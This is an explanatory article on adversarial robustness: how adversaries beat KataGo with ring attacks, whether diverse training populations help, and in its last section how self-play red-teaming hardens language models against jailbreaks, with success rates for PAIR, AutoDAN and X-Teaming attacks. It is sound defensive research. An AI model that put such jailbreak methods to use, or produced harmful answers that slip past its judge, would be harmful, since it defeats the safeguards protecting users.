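The hand-written positions covered only attacks that people had already found, and took up less than 1% of training games. For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of the 2022 network in something closer to an arms race. Each round had two steps:

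1. Train the KataGo copy, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the KataGo copy and train the adversary further, until it wins often enough or the round's computing budget runs out.

The researchers repeated this nine times. In every round, the defending network soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against when it searched with 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary's play was otherwise weak.

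Although each network still lost to new attacks, with at least 16 visits it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well. This goes against the suggestion that a network would forget one ring while learning about the next. Tseng and colleagues think it helped that the training data still contained games from every earlier round, which they had not planned.

The ninth adversary was the real test because no network had trained against it. It won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A win rate below 50% gives no useful lower limit on exploitability, but the 42% is still a sign of weakness because the adversary wins with a ring that an amateur could deal with.

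The adversary had used 26% as much computing as the final network, but this figure depends on what is counted. The network's total includes the earlier adversaries it trained against, and the adversary's total includes all its own earlier versions. Leaving the adversaries out of the network's total would raise the figure to about 33%. Counting only the last round of the adversary's training would lower it to about 4%.

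An outside attacker wouldn't have the networks from the earlier rounds to practise on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary directly against the final network, starting from the same early version that led to the gift attack. Training it took about 5% of the computing used to train the network. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. This adversary also learned to attack a ring of the network's stones. In one game it threatened to cut the ring at one point, and the network defended that point when it should have captured some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then captured the whole ring.

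A third adversary, which passed on its first few moves, won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds seem to have protected the network somewhat when it searches more, since the original adversary beat the undefended network at 4,096 visits.

But the failures may also come from where the adversaries started. None of them trained against a network using more than 512 visits, yet the ninth-round adversary could still win at 65,536. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly whenever the network used 16 visits or more, which could have made the networks from those rounds look robust. The ninth-round adversary beat all three networks, even at 4,096 visits, so the adversaries from those rounds had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack.

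The repair also weakened the network's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final one. Tseng and colleagues had expected some weakening because they used far more training games on the attack than KataGo's developers did.

### Why a known attack is cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, training the defending networks took 282 processor-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much, mostly because the adversaries needed 14 times as many training steps. Each step also took about 30% more processor time.

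The defending network starts as an excellent Go player with one weakness. The frozen adversary exploits that weakness in game after game, so the network gets plenty of practice at correcting it. In the first round, the network's win rate levelled off after only 14 processor-days.

At the start of each round, the adversary's existing attack no longer works, so it has to learn a new one. Like the original adversary, it trains against opponents that search more and more, which makes each game slower to play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that they could have saved 420 of the 1,195 processor-days they used for the fourth adversary.

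Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, despite the 18-to-1 ratio. Defenders can't train against an attack until somebody finds it, so a defender who wants to stay ahead must also spend computation on searching for attacks. In the last round, the defence took 85 processor-days and the adversary that broke it took 1,005, but the adversary needed to succeed only once.

The next variant works because training rewards the network only for handling the rings that appear in its training games. If every ring in those games surrounds a large enemy group, a network that learned to defend only against rings around large groups would do as well in training as one that learned to count the liberties of any ring. An adversary could then beat the first network by making the inner group smaller.

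The adversaries' rings changed in ways like this. The inner group was very large in the second round and small in rounds four to six. In rounds seven and eight it included kos, places where players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth adversary settled on a small diamond. People hardly need to notice these differences, because capturing the inner group before the ring falls works against all of them.

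In the Go Magic interview, Wu says there are so many cases to cover because the winner of a race between two groups can depend on how many liberties each has, which ones they share, the size of their eyes and whether there are kos. Sometimes three or four groups are involved. If the result depended on only six such features with four possibilities each, there would be 4,096 combinations. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved".

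Adding examples has worked better for narrower flaws. According to the researchers who discussed the attack with Wu, Go programs used to mishandle a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and developers fixed this with targeted countermeasures. An opening starts from nearly the same position each time, whereas a ring can form almost anywhere and in many shapes.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training a Go program against enough different attacks may fully protect it. This would require a much more efficient way of finding attacks, or networks that learn more from each one.

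### Replacing the convolutional network

The third repair, using a vision transformer, tests Wu's explanation more directly. In this kind of network, information can pass between any two points on the board within a single layer. The network doesn't have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, so it might avoid counting the same liberties twice. In 2023 Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

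Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch by self-play, using much the same method as KataGo. Training took 563 processor-days, less than 3% of what the 2022 KataGo network needed. The program was weaker than KataGo with the same computing per move, but it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

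The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits. That share is small but surprising, because the adversary loses to amateurs. After further training, it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

This shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, but convolution could still make it worse, and a deeper transformer might avoid it. The result is also weak evidence about how much computation an attack needs. The adversary started with a finished ring attack, and its extra training took about 409 processor-days, nearly three quarters of what the transformer had used.

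Since convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". They suggest that a network that plays only against an equal that chooses moves the same way may stop exploring and settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings, but they have not shown this. The transformer also learned by self-play and saw few rings, so either could explain its defeat. They also leave open the possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning in general.

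A test of networks trained without self-play gives some reason to doubt that self-play is the whole cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One network used only convolution, while the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring.

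| Network | Games lost to the adversary | Average squared error in judging the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution only | 70% | 2.58 |
| Convolution and transformer | 24% | 1.07 |

The convolutional network misjudged rings even though it was never trained by self-play, most likely because rings are rare in human games too. The transformer trained by self-play makes the same mistake without convolution, so neither self-play nor convolution is necessary to produce it. Both networks were trained on very few rings.

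The mixed network's better result suggests that the design still matters. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and KataGo's updated networks also did well until someone trained one against them. The mixed network's judgement was also far from reliable. The scale runs from −1 if White will own a point to +1 if Black will, so a network that always answered 0 (undecided) would have an error of about 1. The mixed network may have been right about most rings and confidently wrong about others, which could give the same average.

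It seems likely that networks learn shortcuts that work on common shapes, and that each new example corrects a shortcut only for similar positions. A lack of examples can't fully explain the weakness, because the network in the nine-round experiment played thousands of games against ring attacks and still lost to the next one. If networks do learn such shortcuts, self-play would explain why nothing challenges them during training, even if it doesn't explain why networks learn them.

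### KataGo's networks since 2024

KataGo has become much stronger since these tests. The update notes on KataGo's training site record a larger network in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. In April 2026 the project began using a still larger network, trained by outside contributors, for self-play. By then the training run, which began in November 2020, had produced about 95 million games.

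The notes contain no claim that any of these networks fixes the problem with rings. The ratings on the site can't show whether one does, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none is trained to find a flaw in its opponents.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give much stronger analysis at about the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These networks would give a better test of the design than the 2024 transformer, which had little training and played worse than KataGo's convolutional networks.

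To find out whether the new networks are safe from rings, researchers would have to train a new adversary against one of them, as they did with the networks of 2023 and 2024. Fewer mistakes in ordinary fights would not prove that the new networks are safe. The old adversaries might also fail against them only because those adversaries learned to beat other networks.

### An experiment to separate the causes

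The most useful missing test would compare the same network trained by self-play and by a population method such as policy-space response oracles, which trains new opponents against mixtures of the old ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such a method might discover the ring attack by itself and remove the weakness through training.

Even if the network from the population run proved more robust, self-play might not be at fault. The population might have produced more rings, and the network might have learned just as much from the same positions in self-play. A third run could check this by starting self-play games from ring positions in the population's games. A fourth run could use self-play with a transformer.

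After training, researchers would freeze the four networks and train adversaries against each, with the same amount of computing and from several starting points. The table shows what should happen if only one explanation is right.

| Training | Network | If self-play is the cause | If convolution is the cause | If too few rings are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Convolutional | Easy to beat | Easy to beat | Easy to beat |
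| Population method | Convolutional | Hard to beat | Easy to beat | Hard to beat, if the population builds rings |
| Self-play with the population's ring positions | Convolutional | Easy to beat | Easy to beat | Hard to beat |
| Self-play | Transformer | Easy to beat | Hard to beat | Easy to beat |

Existing results cover parts of the table. Adversaries beat the self-taught transformer, which is evidence that convolution is not the only cause. They also beat KataGo after it had trained from ring positions, but people wrote many of those positions by hand, and a population might produce a wider variety. Nobody has yet reported results for the second row with a strong Go program. If adversaries easily beat all four networks, the cause would more likely be something the networks share, such as the way deep learning generalises from examples.

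The experiment could be smaller than KataGo's training. Four training runs the size of the 2024 transformer's would take about 2,250 processor-days, roughly as much as training the original adversary took. The population run would have to train its extra opponents within its share of that total, and the attacks afterwards would require additional computation. Using a 13 by 13 board would reduce the computation further, and the board would still be large enough for a ring.

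## Do more varied opponents make a policy more robust?

A population method can teach a Go network about rings only if some of the network's opponents learn to build them. Adding more opponents doesn't guarantee this, because they may all play similarly. Several research groups have therefore rewarded members of a population for being different from one another. Whether this makes the final policy harder to beat depends partly on how difference is defined.

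### Different play and different results

Chess players can differ in how they play, such as how early they castle, and in which opponents they beat. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) call the first behavioural diversity and the second response diversity, and use techniques for both.

Neither kind of difference necessarily makes a population stronger. Suppose a population in the four-move game can add one policy, either Rock, Well, or Paper played with the left hand. The last two columns give the exploitability of the best mixture the population can then play, first if it started with Paper and Scissors, and second if it started with Paper, Scissors, and Well.

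| New policy | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against Well | Added to Paper and Scissors | Added to Paper, Scissors and Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 1/3 | 0 |
| Left-handed Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Well | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Left-handed Paper looks new on video but gets the same results as ordinary Paper, so adding it never helps. Rock's results differ from those of Paper and Scissors, and adding it cuts exploitability from 1/3 to 1/9. Once the population includes Well, adding Rock doesn't reduce exploitability further, even though its results still differ from those of every other strategy.

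The last two columns show population exploitability, a term from *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It is the amount a best response wins against the least exploitable mixture the population can play.

A small difference in play can also determine whether an attack works. A Go program that copied KataGo exactly, except that it captured the group inside a ring in time, would be almost impossible to distinguish from KataGo in ordinary games, but the ring attack would fail against it.

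### Opponents that differ by chance

The simplest way to get variety is to train many opponents from different random starting weights. Czempin and Gleave did this in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). The opponents all had the same network design and the same goal. Training alternated between the opponents learning to beat the frozen main policy and the main policy learning to beat all the frozen opponents. Every policy trained for 25 million steps. Czempin and Gleave then froze the main policy and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

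In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a policy trained by self-play, although some self-play policies were much harder to beat than others. Training against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents made the attack slower, and larger populations generally worked better. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against a self-play policy.

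This protection required about 2 billion training steps in total for the main policy and its 80 opponents, 81 times as many as self-play, while the number of steps the attacker needed less than doubled. An attack on the self-play policy took up to 60% as many steps as its training, compared with at most about 1.5% for the population of 80. By the measure that researchers used for the attacks on KataGo, the population-trained policy therefore took fewer steps to break, relative to its own training, than the self-play policy did.

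Czempin and Gleave think the extra computation needed to train against a population of opponents is often acceptable. A defender may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play against the policy. Extra self-play is usually useless once the policy has stopped improving, but a population gives the defender a way to put more computation toward robustness.

Adversaries that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained policies on average. Against self-play policies, their average result got worse after 20 million steps, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable training. This decline is weak evidence that self-play is safer in the long run, because an attacker can save and use the best version of its adversary.

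The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the real target. The aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. Adversaries could not exploit self-play policies in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave let each player send one of 50 signals to the other. The signals had no effect on the game, and an ideal player would ignore them. With the signals, an adversary playing as the defender scored almost twice as much as the ordinary defender.

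Training with two opponents was enough to remove most of this weakness. Against a policy trained this way, an adversary with 25 million steps of training did no better than an ordinary defender, and after 50 million steps it did only somewhat better. Training with 4, 8 or 16 opponents brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push allows only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. They expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on the number of broad strategies than on the size of the game, but nobody knows how many that would be in Go.

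The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety. Each opponent trained to beat the current main policy, much as AlphaStar's main exploiters did, so a larger population also meant more attempts to find a flaw. Czempin and Gleave ask whether a few opponents that were as different from each other as possible could be as effective as many.

### A bonus for different results

Training opponents to be different requires a measure of difference. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure based on determinants. Despite the paper's title, this measure compares opponents' results rather than their behaviour.

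Let M be a table of results with one row for each policy in the population S, and let L = MMᵀ. Now imagine drawing a random group of policies from S, where the chance of drawing a group is proportional to the determinant of its part of L. The determinant is the square of the volume that the group's rows span, so it is close to zero when two of the policies get nearly proportional results. Policies with similar results therefore seldom appear in the same draw. The diversity of the population is the average number of policies drawn:

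D(S) = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

For a population of Paper and Well, with results against all four moves, the determinants are 1 for drawing nothing, 3 for Paper alone, 3 for Well alone and 9 for both. The average number drawn is (3 + 3 + 2 × 9)/16 = 1.5. If left-handed Paper replaces Well, the determinant for drawing both falls to 0, and the average is 6/7, or about 0.86. For Paper by itself, the average is 0.75. So adding Well to Paper raises diversity by 0.75, while adding a duplicate of Paper raises it by only 0.11.

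The measure also increases very little when a new policy is only a slight variation on an existing one. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of one policy that plays Rock 99% of the time and Scissors 1%, and another that plays them 98% and 2%. Counting the independent rows of the table would treat the second policy as entirely new, but that policy adds very little to D.

In population training, each new policy then maximises

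u(π, σ) + τD(S ∪ {π})

where σ is the current mixture of opponents and τ is the weight of the bonus. The new policy still has to beat the opponents, but it earns extra for doing so in a way that gives an unfamiliar pattern of results.

Perez Nieves and colleagues argue that Balduzzi and colleagues' method, in which each agent trains against those it already beats or draws with, can miss the best policy. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, X, that wins 2/5 of a point from each of the others. X is unbeatable. But Rock trains only against Rock and Scissors, from which it earns a total of 1. X would earn only 4/5 against the same two, so training leaves Rock unchanged. The same holds for Paper and Scissors, and the method never finds X. Ordinary double oracle finds it because, against an equal mixture of the three original moves, X earns 2/5 and each of those moves earns 0. In this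 game, the failure comes from the choice of opponents, and an exact learner needs no diversity bonus to find X.

The bonus did help in larger tests. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their method on payoff tables from 28 games, including one with the results of 888 AlphaStar policies playing each other. On the AlphaStar table, their method brought exploitability close to zero with fewer than 50 of the 888 policies, while the other population methods levelled off at higher values. Their method also brought exploitability close to zero on almost all the other tables.

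These results show that the bonus helps a learner search a fixed table efficiently, but not that the resulting mixture would be safe against every strategy in StarCraft II. An exploitability of zero here means that none of the 888 policies can beat the mixture, but a cannon rush that none of them plays well could still beat it.

### Why different results can mislead

Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that their bonus always enlarges the gamescape, the set of lists of results that mixtures of the population can produce. Yao and colleagues object that a larger gamescape may not make a population less exploitable, and that a population can become less exploitable without its gamescape growing. The gamescape depends on which opponents are in the table, whereas exploitability depends on every possible opponent. A policy can also earn a bonus by losing in an unusual way.

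The proof uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has a strong version of each move. Strong Rock beats Rock as well as Scissors but still loses to Paper, and the other strong moves work the same way. The opponent has only the ordinary moves and has so far used Rock, Paper and an equal mixture of the two. The population of the player with the strong moves contains the first three policies in the table and can add one of the last two.

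| Policy | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors, not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong Rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong Paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong Scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half Rock, half strong Rock | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

Against Rock and Paper, strong Scissors gets exactly the same results as Scissors, so it doesn't enlarge the gamescape, while the half-and-half policy does. A bonus for new results would therefore favor the half-and-half policy, but strong Scissors is the better addition because the opponent may start playing Scissors at any time. Without a new policy, the player can guarantee an average of 1/5 of a point per round. Adding strong Scissors raises this to 1/3, and adding the half-and-half policy leaves it at 1/5.

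Yao and colleagues instead compare what the policies do. Let H be the set of all mixtures of the policies in the population. A new policy π maximises

u(π, σ) + λ min over μ in H of E[Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))]

where π(a|s) is the probability that π chooses action a in situation s, and E averages over the situations that arise when π plays against the opponents. The second term is the distance between the new policy and the most similar mixture that the population can already play, and λ is its weight. In practice, Yao and colleagues don't search all the mixtures. They sample some and use the smallest distance they find.

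Adding a policy outside H makes new mixtures available and keeps the old ones, so population exploitability can't rise, but it may not fall either. Left-handed Paper is far from anything a right-handed population does, so it would earn a large bonus without making the population harder to beat. The term u(π, σ) doesn't prevent this when Paper is already a good response. Measuring behaviour avoids the mistake with strong Scissors, but it can waste training on differences that never affect a game.

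Yao and colleagues also prove that if every new policy is an exact solution of this formula, training cannot stop before the population contains an equilibrium. Neural networks don't find exact solutions, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them, and neither does the one for double oracle.

Their method reached lower exploitability than earlier population methods on the AlphaStar table and in Leduc poker. The Leduc comparison left out the determinant method, which does not scale to reinforcement learning. They could not calculate exploitability in a larger game, the card game Goofspiel with eight point cards, so they played the final agents against one another. Their agent won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63% against a version that trains several responses in parallel, and 64% against Balduzzi and colleagues' method. That last method lost to all three others, so a search for variety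 can make a population weaker. But win rates against three opponents are weak evidence about the worst case, and in Goofspiel a simple counter-strategy beats any policy that doesn't randomise.

### A team of chess players

Zahavy and colleagues wanted variety for a different purpose. They trained ten versions of AlphaZero in a single network, with an extra input that tells the network which player it is. All ten together played as many training games as one ordinary AlphaZero. Player 0 tried only to win. The other nine also earned a bonus for reaching positions unlike those of their closest team-mate:

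bonus = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here ψᵢ describes where player i's pieces stand on average, ψⱼ does the same for the team-mate j whose average is closest, and φ describes the current position. The distance between the two averages is d. When d is below the target ℓ, the bonus pushes the players apart. The bonus is zero when d equals ℓ. When d is above ℓ, the bonus changes sign and pulls the players back together, so that they don't play worse chess just to be different.

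The players developed different styles. One preferred to bring out its king's bishop behind an advanced g-pawn, and another castled later than the rest. Across 3,233 standard openings, the players chose an average of 1.65 different moves per position when each searched 100,000 continuations.

The researchers tested whether this variety helped with puzzles that confuse chess programs. Some were Penrose positions, in which one side has far more pieces but can't break through. Each player searched separately, and a selector chose one player's answer, mainly by how highly the player rated its own move. The team solved two notoriously hard Penrose positions. On a set of 200 puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts, the selector solved 9.2% more than player 0. But on the full set of 53 Penrose positions and other fortresses, it did no better than player 0. The team solved more puzzles if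 it got credit whenever any player found the answer, but that scoring depends on knowing the right answer, which a player in a real game doesn't.

Ten searches use ten times as much computing as one, which could explain some of the benefit. To check this, Zahavy and colleagues trained smaller teams and compared them with player 0 searching several times from different random seeds. The varied teams solved more puzzles at every team size and amount of search tested, so their advantage did not come only from extra attempts.

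They also played the team against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 openings, with both colours and 500 repetitions of each game.

| Who plays for the team | Score against AlphaZero | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every game | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| The best player for each opening, known afterwards | 58.6% | 60.3 |

Player 0's result is the best evidence here that variety can improve a single policy. It shared its network and training games with nine team-mates, yet it was stronger than an AlphaZero trained alone on the whole budget. Zahavy and colleagues think it benefited from more varied games. But they trained only one team of this size, and the 30-point lead is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it.

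The further 20 points from choosing a player for each opening don't show that the team is robust. The selector chose each player using results against the same AlphaZero in the other 499 repetitions. It therefore relied on knowing the opponent, like the sets of cats and mice whose expertise was much higher than their robustness. Player 0 was the best overall but not the best in any single opening, so the team gained by using specialists, each with its own weaknesses. An attacker could learn which specialist plays each opening and prepare for it. Nobody trained an adversary against the team, so its exploitability is unknown.

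Zahavy and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing training opponents, including PSRO, and none did substantially better than plain self-play. They suggest that chess strategies rarely form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Changing the starting positions had a much larger effect than adding players. With a smaller training budget, ordinary AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the Penrose set. When it could start self-play games from those positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96.2%. It also solved 88.2% of held-out positions after training on the rest of the set. But training on one type of Penrose position carried over poorly to another type, of which it solved 11.8%. Similarly, after training on ring positions, KataGo did well on familiar shapes but failed on new ones.

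### New exploiters in Street Fighter

In 2024, *FightLadder* tested robustness more directly. Both players controlled the same character in the video game Street Fighter II, one starting on the left and one on the right. The researchers froze each method's highest-rated policy and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives averages over three repetitions, with the left-hand policy first. Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, reprints these numbers.

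| Training method | Training steps (left) | Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent | | | 99%, 99% |
| Two separate learners | 46 million | 1,082, 1,164 | 96%, 91% |
| Two separate learners, one slower | 51 million | 1,080, 919 | 96%, 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1,079, 1,150 | 100%, 95% |
| PSRO | 176 million | 1,262, 1,517 | 97%, 88% |
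| League | 647 million | 1,682, 1,503 | 94%, 94% |

The exploiters won at least 88% of their games against every policy, so none was close to an equilibrium. The researchers conclude that league training and PSRO can still make a policy more robust, because exploiters did slightly worse against policies trained with these methods than against the policy trained on the built-in opponent. But that last policy had never faced an opponent that could learn. Two separate learners, each training against the other's current version, did about as well as the league using one fourteenth of the training steps.

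League training made the left-hand policy much stronger. It was rated 600 points above the separate learner, a gap that normally means winning about 97% of games. Yet the exploiter's win rate fell only from 96% to 94%, a drop smaller than the variation between repetitions. Training against varied opponents can therefore make a policy much better at beating ordinary opponents while leaving it almost as easy to exploit.

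When exploiters end up winning nearly every game against all the policies, we can't tell from their final win rates whether some policies took much longer to beat. Czempin and Gleave measured that time and found that training against more varied opponents increased it. In Street Fighter, the extra practice might also have delayed the exploiters, but the table lists only their final win rates.

### Which opponents are worth adding

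The four-move game gives a test for whether a new policy is worth adding to the population. The test is how well the new policy does against the mixture of opponents that does the most damage to the population. If the new policy does no better than the present members, adding it can't lower population exploitability, because the same mixture can still do the same damage.

For a population of Paper and Scissors, one such mixture plays Scissors two thirds of the time and Well one third. Against it, Paper and Scissors each lose an average of 1/3, while Rock wins 1/3 and Well wins 2/3. Left-handed Paper also loses 1/3, so the test correctly rejects this duplicate of Paper, however different it looks.

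In a large game, nobody knows the most damaging opponents in advance, and developers usually look for them by training exploiters. Variety can't fully replace exploiters, because without them a developer can't tell which differences between opponents matter. It is more useful for keeping several exploiters from finding the same flaw. Variety is most likely to help when a game has many strategies that need different responses, and when the opponents keep adapting to the main policy.

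*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learner that plays some of its games against 43 fixed programs and the rest against another learner. Games against the fixed programs train it to beat many styles of play, while games against the other learner are meant to guard against exploitation.

Extra opponents waste training when they repeat one another, when they differ only in ways that don't affect the result, or when a few opponents already cover the game's main strategies, as in Simple Push. With a fixed training budget, they can also hurt the main policy, because training them uses up games that it could have trained on.

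A fair comparison would therefore give every method the same total compute, including what its opponents use. One main policy would train by self-play, another against a single exploiter that gets all the compute set aside for opponents, and a third against many exploiters from different random starts. Two more would train against exploiters that get a bonus, in one case for producing different results and in the other for playing differently. Without the single exploiter, the comparison could not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of searching harder for flaws.

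Researchers would then freeze the five main policies and record how much compute new adversaries need to reach a given win rate against each. They could start with Leduc poker, where they can calculate exploitability exactly and check that the adversaries aren't missing weaknesses, then move to a game such as Go on a small board. If beating the policies that faced many exploiters took no more compute than beating the one that faced a single exploiter, the added variety would not have been worthwhile.

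## Does the argument hold for language models?

Conversations with a language model lack the fixed rules, known set of moves and clear winner of chess, Go and StarCraft II. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 fragments, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points in Go. No rule settles whether an answer is harmful, so researchers usually have another model judge it. Developers still use self-play to make language models safer. As in Go, the question is whether an attacker and a defender that train together will find the important weaknesses, or whether someone has to search for them separately.

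### One model that attacks and defends

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to play both sides of a safety game. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from a list of harmful and harmless requests. Each game has four steps:

1. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request from the list. It tries to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
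2. As the defender, the same model sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Both sides can reason privately before they write.
3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely, in both roles.

Half the requests are harmless, because a defender that met only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The defender gains a fixed amount for an answer without harmful content and loses it otherwise. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite score, so this part of the game is zero-sum. If both amounts are 1, the defender scores:

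| | Refuses | Answers without harmful content | Answers with harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Harmless request** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler scoring rule, in which an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one at least 0 and a refusal exactly 0. If attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. If some request drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would score −1 each time. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which never scores below 0, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium.

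The proof assumes a fixed answer to each request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, in which case the argument limits only the average score for each request. A defender that gave an unsafe answer, worth −1, half the time and a fully helpful one, worth 1, the other half would still average 0. The rewards in the table rule this out. A perfect defender scores the maximum of 2 on every request, so an equilibrium defender must also average 2 on each, which is possible only if all its answers score 2.

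The guarantee also depends on the judge. An equilibrium defender could still give kinds of harmful answers that the judge fails to detect. Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had only learned to score well with the judge used in training, and found that a model trained with one judge also did well when another scored it. This reduces the concern, though two judges may make the same mistake.

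Full convergence is a stronger assumption. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. They stopped training after 200 steps, and the current model always played both roles and never faced past versions. Because both roles use the same network, they may have the same blind spots, as both sides did in KataGo's self-play.

### Results against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

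The training made the models safer. The table shows how often the largest of the five, with 14 billion parameters, gave a harmful answer to a disguised harmful request. The middle column is for a model that trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks.

| Test | Before training | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
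| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

In two tests, the model still answered about 96% of the harmless requests designed to look harmful, so it did not achieve this by refusing nearly everything. Self-play beat training on fixed attacks in three of the four tests, although the WildJailbreak test was partly familiar to the model because the requests used in training came from the same collection.

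Prepared attacks can't adjust to the model they face. Liu and colleagues therefore also used three automated methods that do. These are the attackers' success rates before and after self-play training:

| Attack method | 3-billion model | 7-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30% → 15% | 31% → 19% | 22% → 11% |
| AutoDAN | 52% → 45% | 56% → 34% | 17% → 11% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

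X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded most of the time. The training game had only one message and one answer, so its equilibrium guarantee would not cover such an attack even if training had reached the equilibrium. An attacker in Go has to play by the rules that KataGo trained on, but people who attack a language model don't have to keep to the format of its training game. None of the three methods trains a new attacker against the finished model, although attackers trained that way eventually beat KataGo's repaired networks.

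In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained separate attacker and defender models whose goals are not exact opposites, so the game is not zero-sum. Their judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, which may make it harder to fool. The defender became both more helpful and more resistant to attack. But the equilibrium guarantee covers only zero-sum games, so the evidence for this method has to come from tests.

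### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker can settle on a single tactic, just as the hockey attackers each settled on one shot. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. They sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% used the same one. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, probably because the defender learned to stop each tactic as it became common.

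Training attackers and defenders together has not always kept the attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Their attackers worked well, even on models they had not trained against, but their attacks became less varied during training. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve this. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this loss of variety may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

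Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with other models. For each harmful request b, Tava measured the average distance d between the attacker's attempts, using a network that places texts with similar meanings close together. The share of variety that the attacker keeps is then

Σ d(b, trained attacker) / Σ d(b, untrained attacker)

After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the share was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. The attackers' success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level, so a short experiment could have given the opposite result.

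The test covered only 26 requests, and distance between texts is an imperfect measure because two attacks with different wording may exploit the same weakness, much as left-handed Paper gets the same results as ordinary Paper. The test also measured only the attacker, so it can't show how much the narrowing harms the defender.

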